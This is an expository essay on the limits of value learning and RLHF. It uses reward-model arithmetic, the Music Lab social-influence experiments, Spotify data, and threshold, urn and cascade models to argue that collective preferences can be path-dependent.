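# The unpredictability of collective human preferences as a limit on value learning

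## What does a system need to know in order to learn human values?

Value learning is the attempt to infer from people's behaviour or feedback what they want or value, so that an AI system can act on it. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers study it because nobody knows how to write down what people want in a form that a machine can follow. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then have a more intelligent system bring about as many of them as possible. Taken literally, that goal favours mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. If a rule banned dolls, the system would just use the next easiest method. Soares compared the task with recognising cats in video. No one can formally define how a cat looks, but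 engineers can train a recogniser on labelled pictures, and perhaps they could train a system in the same way on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad.

The comparison brings an assumption with it. The cat was in the picture before anyone labelled it.

How much a system needs to know depends on what it is meant to do. The most demanding goal is ambitious value learning, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). It would use human behaviour to derive an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. The function would have to capture what humans care about well enough that a more capable system could maximise it and make the world better than people could themselves. Shah assumed unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from putting a person into simulated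 environments with false memories, in order to settle first whether a right answer could be defined at all. Narrow value learning, the subject of Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), aims only at behaviour that people want within some domain, with no guarantee about situations unlike those in the data. The difference between the two is one of degree. Learning what food someone likes is very narrow, while learning a person's life goals and helping to reach them is close to ambitious value learning.

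A reader of the 2018 essay objected that, even with unlimited data, the simulations would not return one consistent utility function, because a person given different experiences will end up with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, memories included. But Shah conceded that anyone who accepts the objection has good reason to think "the whole framework of getting the true human utility function is doomed", and agreed that it is broadly correct that even considered life goals might depend on which persuasive moral argument someone happens to hear. A system that only suggests lunches can work despite much of this inconsistency, but the problem is much more serious for one that steers the long-term future.

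Most methods, narrow or ambitious, assume that a person has preferences, that the person's choices or answers reveal them with some error, and that more data reduces the error. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide the version common in AI training into three claims: each person has a preference about the answer in front of them, the task captures that preference, and pooling people's responses recovers the true signal when they disagree. They think these assumptions are a fair approximation when people understand the question the same way, hold lasting views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views.

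### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this picture into practice by training a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's judgements of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was behind the success of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer training process that also includes methods that reward answers a program can check. RLHF matters most for qualities such as style, which a program cannot check in this way.

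The modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

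With language models, people compare two answers to the same request. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot what to have for lunch. Answer A recommends lentil soup and answer B recommends a burger, and annotators, the people who judge answers for the developers, pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives the answers scores, rA and rB, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores into a probability:

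P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If rA is 1.5 and rB is 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and a score has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

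To fit the scores, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the known choices and looking for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators pick the soup answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. But with only 100 annotators, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, which puts the gap between 0.6 and 1.5. If 10,000 annotators split the same way, the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04. More data also reduces error in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

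Some uncertainty does not shrink with more data. A 73–27 split could come from people who all mildly prefer soup and pick it about three times in four, from 73 people who always want soup and 27 who always want a burger, or from people who have no preference and tend to pick whichever answer appears first on the screen. The gap is 1 in each case. Another 10,000 annotators answering on the same screen would pin down the gap to another decimal place but would not show which case produced it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but random errors are still compatible with an underlying ranking.

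### Choices, preferences, values and popularity

Lunch also illustrates the differences between several things that are all called "what people want". When Maria takes the lentil soup in her office canteen on Tuesday, she makes a choice, which is an event the till can record. A preference is a ranking. Maria ranks soup above burgers, whether she shows it by choosing or says so. Her choice may not reflect her preference, since she may have taken the soup only because the queue for burgers was long. A value is a broad and lasting commitment that guides many particular preferences. Maria may avoid meat because she cares about animals, and the same commitment may determine which shoes she buys and which charities she supports. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also has a technical meaning, an estimate of future reward, and Lambert warns that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two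 senses.) Popularity is a fact about the canteen as a whole, such as the soup selling out by one o'clock, and is not contained in any one diner's ranking.

Each step from one of these to the next needs information that the previous step does not supply. A system has to know about the queue to infer Maria's preference from her choice. Her preference for soup could equally well reflect a concern for animals or a tight budget, which would lead her to different choices if the price of the soup doubled. To predict which dish sells out from everyone's preferences, a system would need to know who comes in first and who looks at whose tray. Sotala argued early on, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, that preference is not enough to define human values, and proposed defining them as mental representations of what the brain has learned to find rewarding.

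Most alignment research does not distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% relied on maximising a utility function. A few researchers were careful about what they had measured. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

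These percentages come from a sample that was likely to overrepresent work on preferences, because the reviewers began with four famous papers on training from human feedback and drew the rest from well-cited work of 2016 to 2024 that cites them. Pairs of readers gave the same answer 86% of the time on whether a paper works with preferences or principles, 75% on whether it defines values, and only 51% on whether it treats values as fixed, so the review's figure of 53% for papers that treat values as fixed is not very reliable. The finding that papers often leave values undefined still looks solid. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate analysis of 172 papers, also identifies the lack of definitions as a problem.

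### Three ways the assumption can fail

The simplest cause of failure is a shortage of data. Someone who has watched Maria eat two lunches knows little about her tastes. A reward model has a similar problem because it also scores answers that nobody has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference in those cases "underdetermined". Soares retells an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the rest on a sunny one, so the program learned to detect brightness instead. Pictures of tanks in sunshine would have exposed the mistake.

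More data helps when a question has a definite answer. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Voters can see the running total, so the votes partly reflected how popular an answer already was. As the data grew, the models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also improved on mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference.

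A flat curve is weak evidence that there was nothing to learn on subjective questions. Wang and colleagues point to style as an explanation, because the judges behind some of the tests favored long, rich answers while the models grew more neutral about style with training. Settled differences between people could also flatten the curve. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that seven reward models scored from 59% to 84% on a test of correctness but all scored between 60% and 69% on everyday subjective tasks, and attributes this to people wanting different things. If so, a single score per answer cannot fit everyone, and the remedy is more data about each person.

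The assumption fails in a different way when the outcome depends on chance events that have not happened yet. Suppose a canteen installs a screen showing how many portions of each dish have gone, and a survey that morning has accurately recorded every diner's ranking of the dishes. If some diners follow the crowd, the first few orders influence later ones, and who orders first depends on whose meeting happened to end early. The survey could not have recorded this because it had not happened yet. Such an outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the starting conditions. A forecaster might still learn the odds that the soup sells out, and anyone can learn the result afterwards. Researchers have measured the size of this effect among real people in artificial music markets, where separate groups choose from the same songs. Chance can also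 affect an individual's preferences. If Maria comes to like lentil soup because her colleagues happened to be eating it, then what she prefers next year depends partly on an accident this year.

A person may also have no preference yet for the system to find. Suppose the canteen announces a stew of fermented beans that Maria has never tasted, and a form asks her to rate it against the curry. She gives it a six. Her rating may be a constructed preference, which she formed while answering and which would have been different if the form had used other wording or listed another dish. It may also be a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the difference matters for training, because a constructed preference still carries some information about what the person weighs, while a non-attitude carries none. In both cases, collecting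 more forms would not reveal an earlier ranking, because Maria had none before she read the form.

More data helps only when the problem is a shortage of data. How far value learning can go therefore depends on how common the other two obstacles are, and experiments can test for both. An experimenter could repeat the lunch hour with the same diners, none of whom know about the first run. If a different dish sells out, chance affected the result. The experimenter could also ask Maria about the stew again a week later, in different words. If her rating falls from six to three and nothing has happened in between to change her mind, her first answer reflected very little of her own preference.

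## Do identical groups of people come to like the same things?

To approximate having the same people choose again with no memory of the first time, an experimenter can divide a large crowd at random, give every group the same options, and let people see only their own group's choices. Researchers call this a multiple-worlds experiment. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known one, with 14,341 people on a music website named Music Lab, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

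Hit songs, books and films sell many times more than the average, which suggests that they are better in some way people can notice. Yet experts regularly fail to pick them in advance. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. The publishers may have misjudged a book that people were bound to love, but sales figures cannot show whether they did, because the book came out only once.

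### How Music Lab worked

The songs had to be new to the participants. The researchers drew about 200 bands at random from a site where bands posted their music, dropped those that had toured widely or had a large online following, and ended up with 48 songs by 48 bands. A student radio DJ and the music editor of the teen website that supplied most of the participants recognised none of them. When the researchers asked participants about three similar bands and a made-up one called Peter on Fire, roughly as many claimed to have heard of the real bands as the made-up one.

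Each visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles. Visitors clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it free. The website put a fifth of the visitors, about 1,400 people, in an independent group who saw only the names and titles. It divided the rest among eight "influence worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many times people in that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, though keener listeners raised the averages to nearly four listens and a little over one download.

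The researchers ran this experiment twice, with new people each time. In the grid version, 7,149 people each saw the songs in a different random order. In the ranked version, 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds. Ranking made popularity affect what people listened to much more strongly. In the grid version, visitors to the influence worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was then most popular, against 7% for a song of average popularity. In the ranked version, the top song had almost a 50% chance, against about 5% for one in the middle.

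Some of that difference comes from position alone, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. Later experimenters separated the effect of position from that of popularity information, and *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that one team found the effect of position to be twice as large. The result is path-dependent in either case, because earlier downloads decided which song was at the top.

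### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its market share, the fraction of all downloads in its world. They asked how unequal the shares were within a world and how much a song's share differed between worlds.

For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It is 0 when all songs have the same share and approaches 1 when one song has nearly everything. If there are S songs and mᵢ is the share of song i, then

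G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

A song's unpredictability is the difference between its shares in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of this figure over all the songs.

Suppose that there are only three songs and two worlds:

| Song | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
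| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Within world 1, the gaps between songs are 0.3 (A and B), 0.5 (A and C) and 0.2 (B and C), which add up to 1.0. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the sum is 2.0, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. World 2 has the same coefficient, although a different song won. U is the average of the last column, (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.20. A market can be very unequal and still turn out the same way every time. For example, if song A had won both worlds with the same 60%, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.33 but U would be zero.

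The eight groups were alike only on average, since they contained different people, and any two groups of 700 will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the researchers split the independent group at random into two halves of about 700, measured how far the halves differed, and repeated this 1,000 times. Differences between the influence worlds can be attributed to social influence only if they exceed those between the halves.

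### What happened in the eight worlds

They did differ by more in both versions, and the gap was too large to put down to chance (p < 0.01). All the influence worlds were also more unequal than the independent group. Salganik and Watts report Gini coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42 in the influence worlds of the grid version, against 0.24 without influence, and 0.45 to 0.56 in those of the ranked version, against 0.19 without. The increase in inequality from the grid version to the ranked version is about as large as the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria at the time.

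Unpredictability was also about 50% higher in the ranked version than in the grid version, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the grid version and 74% in the ranked version. The researchers doubted that this had much effect, but the comparisons within each version are still safer to rely on because participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not.

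*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists the downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, the first song in the data file. In the eight worlds of the grid version, it had 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads. If these counts varied only because of chance in who took part, they would typically differ from their average of 23 by about 5. They differ by about 11. Yet the song took 2.8% of all downloads across the eight worlds, the same share as in the independent group, where people chose alone. The average over the worlds therefore matched people's independent choices, even though any one world could be far off.

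Other songs varied more. The Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts on one that came first in one world and fortieth in another. According to the 2006 abstract, the best songs "rarely did poorly", the worst rarely did well, and any other result was possible. In the body of the paper, Salganik and colleagues made the slightly stronger claim that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well. "Best" here means most popular among participants in the independent group, who could not see one another's choices, and is not a measure of artistic merit.

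Salganik and Watts calculated how much knowing those tastes would help a forecaster in the ranked version. A forecaster who guesses that all 48 songs will get equal shares of the downloads makes a total error of 0.77, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible. One who uses the shares from the independent group makes an error of 0.65, which is only 16% lower.

That figure probably makes people's tastes look less informative than they were. The independent group spread its downloads very evenly, so each song's share was close to 1/48. This method therefore could not have removed more than about half of the error, even if the songs had ranked the same in all eight worlds. A forecaster who knew that influence widens the gaps between songs' shares would have done better. But no single forecast could have been right for all eight worlds, because their results differed.

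A real market supplies only one world, which is a problem for value learning. A system that inferred people's tastes from one world's download chart would have learned a different ranking from another world's chart, even though the people in the two worlds were no different on average. More downloads from the same world would not have helped much, because both measures had levelled off before the end. Salganik and Watts describe this as a paradox. Download counts give each listener real and often useful information, but the more listeners use it, the less anyone can learn from the final counts about what they would have chosen alone. The StackExchange votes that Wang and colleagues used to train reward models have the same weakness.

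### False rankings

If early luck can make a song popular, an experimenter should be able to do the same with false download counts. Salganik and Watts tested this in a further experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). The paper covers 12,207 people, 3,984 of whom saw false counts. One influence world continued from the true counts. In two others, the researchers inverted the songs' popularity before anyone arrived, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai started with 10 downloads in the world with true counts and 31 in the inverted ones. After that, the counts rose only when someone downloaded a song.

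Many songs kept the standing that the false counts had given them, so popularity that began as a fiction became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run. Epstein and colleagues, who review the experiment, add that the distortion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and that people downloaded fewer songs overall. The totals that Salganik published show how many fewer:

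| What people saw | People | Listens per person | Downloads per person | Listens that led to a download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest counts | 2,015 | 7.2 | 1.44 | 20.1% |
| Inverted counts, first world | 2,014 | 6.2 | 1.09 | 17.6% |
| Inverted counts, second world | 1,970 | 6.4 | 1.10 | 17.1% |
| No counts | 3,997 | 7.5 | 1.27 | 16.9% |

People who saw inverted counts downloaded 24% fewer songs than people who saw true counts, and also fewer than people who saw no counts. They tried fewer songs, perhaps because the ones at the top of the list put them off, and they kept a smaller fraction of what they tried than people who saw true counts. There was only one world with true counts, so its lead in downloads may be partly luck, but the two worlds with inverted counts had very similar results.

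This result limits what one can conclude from the eight worlds. If listeners had simply liked whatever was ranked highly, a false ranking would have produced as many downloads as a true one. They evidently had tastes of their own, and the false ranking made it harder for them to find songs that suited them. A later reanalysis of the 2006 data also suggests this, since it found that the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

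### Other people and other goods

American teenagers may be unusually ready to follow a crowd. To check, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who had taken part in an unrelated online study. They were older, more often male and less often American than the participants in the ranked version. They listened to twice as many songs and rated them lower, at an average of 2.6 stars instead of 3.3.

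The new crowd produced about the same inequality in its influence worlds, and these worlds again differed from each other more than the halves of an independent group did. The new crowd's worlds seem to have differed less than the teenagers' did, though the new crowd had only two. The researchers suspected that people who try more songs are less likely to overlook a good one. Knowing the independent group's tastes also helped more here, cutting the forecast error by 38%.

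The new crowd did pick different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, but the new participants put it sixth in one world and fifth in the other. The correlation between the songs' average ranks in the two groups was only 0.52, compared with 0.93 between the grid and ranked versions, where the participants were similar. Switching from the grid to the ranked version made the market much more unequal but left the songs' average order almost intact. That order did change with the new audience, while inequality stayed about the same, so tastes clearly influenced the outcome, even though they did not fully determine it.

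*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) describes an Italian experiment in which showing people how popular songs were did not change which ones they bought. The 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, came to computer labs to hear ten American hits of 1968 that almost none of them knew. Each had 1.98 euros to spend on songs at 0.99 euros each. Some saw star ratings or download counts based on the choices of an earlier control group. They listened to more songs than the control group but bought the same ones. Purchases did change when the songs were moved into a list that people had to scroll through, with the most popular at the top.

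The most likely explanation is that these students did not need anyone's advice. They had only ten songs and spent nearly 17 minutes on them on average, whereas the typical Music Lab visitor heard one song out of 48. Epstein and colleagues make this argument, and add that a supervised lab makes people more attentive than they are when browsing at home. The Italian experiment also had no separate worlds. Everyone who saw counts saw the same ones, and these favored songs that similar students had already preferred, so the experiment could not have shown whether an early accident would lead one group to prefer different songs. It does suggest that popularity has much less influence when people have time to try everything.

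Epstein and colleagues tested whether the Music Lab results hold for pictures. On their website, visitors could breed "ganimals", AI-generated hybrids of animals such as an alligator and a dog, and vote for their favourites by feeding them. In half of the 16 worlds, visitors saw the number of votes, and animals with more votes looked bigger. Popularity was more unequal in those worlds, with an average Gini coefficient about 0.08 higher, and the animals' shares also differed more from world to world.

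The support is firmer for inequality than for unpredictability. Epstein and colleagues had planned for 1,000 voters but got 549, or about 34 per world, because the project attracted little attention during the Covid pandemic. They tested inequality as they had announced in advance, but changed their measure of unpredictability afterwards because the numbers were small. In testing unpredictability, they also treated 24 pairs of worlds as separate observations, although each world belongs to three pairs. Another flaw should have reduced the difference between the two kinds of world. Half of the animals displayed in every world were those with the most votes there, so the supposedly independent voters were not entirely independent.

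Without visible votes, most worlds settled on pictures of animals with a head, eyes and a nose. Several of the worlds with visible votes drifted towards underwater creatures that had none of these. Epstein and colleagues take this to suggest that influence can help groups explore, though only one of their three measures of how far the worlds had diverged showed a clear effect across all 16 worlds. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion from an experiment in which 1,008 people viewed a market of images and then added their own drawings.

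*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the Music Lab design with language models in place of people, again with 48 songs and eight influence worlds. The result is a reason not to assume that a group of AI judges would be immune to herding, though it is not evidence about human tastes.

### From an artificial market to Spotify

Music Lab left out most of what makes songs popular, including advertising, critics and radio. Its participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs with one another, and they saw other people's choices only as a number beside each title. Salganik and colleagues acknowledged all this, and expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. They could not rule out leaks between the worlds, but thought any leaks would have made the worlds more alike and so hidden some of the effect.

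Using unknown songs probably has the opposite effect. People who know nothing about the 48 bands have little to go on except the counts, so the experiment may exaggerate what happens with music people already know.

Data from Spotify support that suspicion. In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) studied more than a million people who used the service's social features in 2016. When someone a user followed took up an artist who was new to that user, they checked whether the user did the same within a week. They counted 15.6 million such exposures to 1,521 artists, leaving out the biggest stars.

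Influence is hard to measure because people follow others who share their tastes, and two friends may discover the same band separately. Arvidsson and colleagues therefore sorted music into 300 fine-grained styles, such as death metal or 1980s pop, and compared each exposed user with unexposed users who had similar listening habits. Exposure made a user 3.6 times as likely to take up the artist. The figure was 9.6 when the researchers compared exposed users with randomly chosen ones, so much of the apparent influence came from shared taste. The effect was smaller for better-known artists.

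It was also small in absolute terms. Exposed users took up the artist only 18,208 times, or about once in 860 exposures. The exposed users probably include many who never noticed what the other person was listening to.

Arvidsson and colleagues mainly wanted to know what kind of influence could separate popularity from taste. They call influence narrow when it exposes people only to things they would probably have liked anyway, and wide when it draws them outside their usual range. If metal fans hear only from other metal fans, influence may speed up a metal band's success without changing which styles are popular overall. The influence they observed on Spotify was partly wide. Exposure multiplied the chance of adoption by about 4.1 for artists who fitted a user's tastes poorly and by 3.5 for those who fitted well, although users still adopted the poorly fitting artists far less often. According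 to Linköping University (2025), where the three work, friends whose tastes partly overlap have the most effect, because people with identical tastes have nothing new to offer and people with very different tastes have little influence.

To see how this could affect a whole market, the researchers simulated 500 listeners repeatedly choosing among 100 artists. Each choice depended partly on the listener's fixed personal tastes and partly on what the people they followed had just chosen. The final popularity ranking matched the one that tastes alone would have produced when influence was strong but narrow, but differed from it when influence was both strong and wide.

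The evidence from real listeners therefore shows only that they influence one another beyond their usual tastes. The collective result comes from the simulation. Its listeners were very suggestible, since the versions in the study's supplement give other people's choices a weight of 75% to 99%. The study does not show how far the 2016 charts departed from what real listeners would have chosen alone.

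## How can steady individual tastes produce different collective results?

The eight worlds of Music Lab ended up with different hits, although their members were alike on average. Groups can end up far apart even when seeing what others download changes nobody's taste, and sociologists, mathematicians and economists have built simple models of how this happens. In some models, chance decides the result, so nobody could have foreseen it. In another, people's preferences fully determine the result, but a tiny error in measuring those preferences is enough to ruin the forecast.

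### A riot that depends on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one, such as whether to join a strike or walk out of a boring lecture. His main example was a riot, which is safer to join when it is large because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. An instigator has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, while a cautious person might have a threshold of 80.

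Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but no one joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The crowd now has one rioter instead of 100, although its average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

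Granovetter's general rule is short. If F(x) is the fraction of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the fraction rioting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, F(2%) is 3%, and the process never stalls. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is still 1%, so it stalls at once.

Less contrived thresholds can behave similarly. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. About six people rioted when it was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just above. He also imagined a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of those crowds would contain no instigator, and about 14% would contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so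 roughly half of the crowds would have one rioter or none. The whole crowd would riot only about 3% of the time. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

Granovetter concluded that inferring people's dispositions from what a group did is risky. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens who watched a troublemaker. A system that learned preferences from behaviour would make the same mistake, inferring that 100 people in the first crowd were keen to riot and that 99 of nearly the same people in the second were not.

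Yet nothing random happens in the square. The same thresholds always produce the same number of rioters, and because nobody leaves the riot, the order in which people notice it does not affect the final number. The outcome is therefore not path-dependent, although it is very sensitive to the thresholds. A forecaster who knew every threshold would always be right, but recording a single 2 as a 1 could make the forecast wrong by 99 people.

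The sensitivity also depends on how rigidly these imaginary people behave. Granovetter assumed that everyone can see everyone else and that thresholds are fixed. When he let people give more weight to their friends, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the crowd more predictable. For example, if anyone else in the crowd that stalled at one rioter throws a stone on a whim, there are two rioters, so the people with threshold 2 join and everyone else follows.

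### An urn that settles somewhere different each time

Chance plays a much larger part in Pólya's urn, which Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, describes as the starting point for a family of models. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In a canteen, each diner would pick soup or curry with a probability equal to that dish's share of the portions sold so far, counting one imaginary portion of each at the start.

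The first ball is red half the time. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of another red is 2/3. So the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After ten draws there are eleven possible results, from no reds to ten, and each has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. This is because any particular order of draws with k reds has a probability of k!(10 − k)!/11!, and there are 10!/(k!(10 − k)!) such orders. The product is 10!/11! = 1/11, whatever k is. Ten tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, give five heads about 25% of the time and ten heads less than 0.1% of the time.

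According to *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014), every split remains equally likely after any number of draws. But the share of red in each urn settles down. After 1,000 draws an urn holds 1,002 balls, and one more can change the share of red by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Two urns filled in the same way might settle at 71% and 20% red, and a person who watched only the first might well conclude that something about it favours red. Early draws have by far the most influence, and an urn whose first draw is red has a 75% chance of ending up mostly red.

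The urn's starting contents are its only equivalent of tastes, so a forecaster who knows everything about it in advance can still give only the odds of each outcome. Those odds depend on the starting contents and the rule for adding balls. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour typically settles within about four percentage points of an even split, because the first few draws barely change the proportions among 200 balls. If the chance of drawing a colour grows with the square of its number of balls, which gives popularity more weight, one colour eventually gets every further draw.

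A smaller change can remove the randomness from the final result. Pemantle describes a variant, due to Bernard Friedman, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. The share of red then always approaches one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, though with those numbers it would take longer than any real market could last. If each draw adds two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the effect of the early draws fades within a few hundred draws. A few people regularly choosing the less popular dish could do the same in a canteen.

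### How a sensible crowd picks the wrong dish

Unlike the automatic copying in the urn, people in an information cascade copy one another because it is reasonable to do so. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) assumed that everyone wants the same thing but nobody is sure which option provides it.

Suppose a canteen introduces two dishes that nobody has tasted, and everyone would prefer the same one after tasting both. Each diner gets a private hint, perhaps from the smell, that points to the better dish 60% of the time. Diners choose one after another, and can see which dishes earlier diners took but not what hints they had. They toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

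The first diner follows her hint, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he takes the same dish. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If the first two choose the same dish, the third should take it too, even if her own hint favours the other one, because the first diner certainly had a hint in its favour and the second probably did, which together outweigh her one hint against. Since she would copy them whatever her hint was, later diners can't infer it from her choice. The fourth diner therefore knows no more than she did, so he and everyone after him copy too.

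| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the better dish | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 | Everyone takes the better dish |
| Both take the worse dish | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28 | Everyone takes the worse dish |
| One of each | 0.24 | The third diner starts afresh |

Since a split merely restarts the process, the chance that the crowd locks onto the worse dish is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or 36.8%. For hints that are right with probability p, the general formula is

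P(wrong) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

A diner who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, and watching a long queue of other people hardly improves on that. The crowd's error rate depends on how people break ties. If they follow their own hint instead of tossing a coin, the crowd goes wrong 30.8% of the time. If 101 diners had pooled their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. Cascades also start quickly when people break ties by tossing a coin, with a less than 0.1% chance that none has begun by the time ten diners have chosen.

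The order in which people receive hints can determine what the whole group chooses. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of four people with two hints favoring soup and two favoring curry. Everyone takes whichever dish the first two hints favor. The paper adds that a first chooser known to be even slightly better informed than the rest can start a cascade alone. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Jewish high court guarded against this by voting in reverse order of seniority.

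A cascade is also easy to break, because it depends only on the first few people's hints, no matter how many others have followed them. In an example from the 1992 paper, private hints are right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. If about ten public hints, each no more reliable than a private one, are released along the way, the chance rises to 98%. Cascades may not form at all if people can adjust their choices finely enough to show how strong their hints were, which they can't do when choosing between two dishes.

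In this model, a forecaster who knew every diner's hint and place in the queue would be uncertain only about the coin tosses. But before lunch, nobody has smelled the food and there is no queue, so a forecast made then can give only the odds, 63 to 37. Even a perfect survey of preferences would not improve the forecast, because it would show only that everyone wants the better dish. More than a third of the time, an observer who inferred preferences from the day's sales would conclude that nearly everyone prefers a dish that nobody would choose after tasting both.

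### Taste or attention?

Music Lab differed from all these models because its participants could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it. Someone drawn to a song by its download count could still dislike it. The website recorded both listens and downloads, so researchers could later separate the decision to try a song from the decision to keep it.

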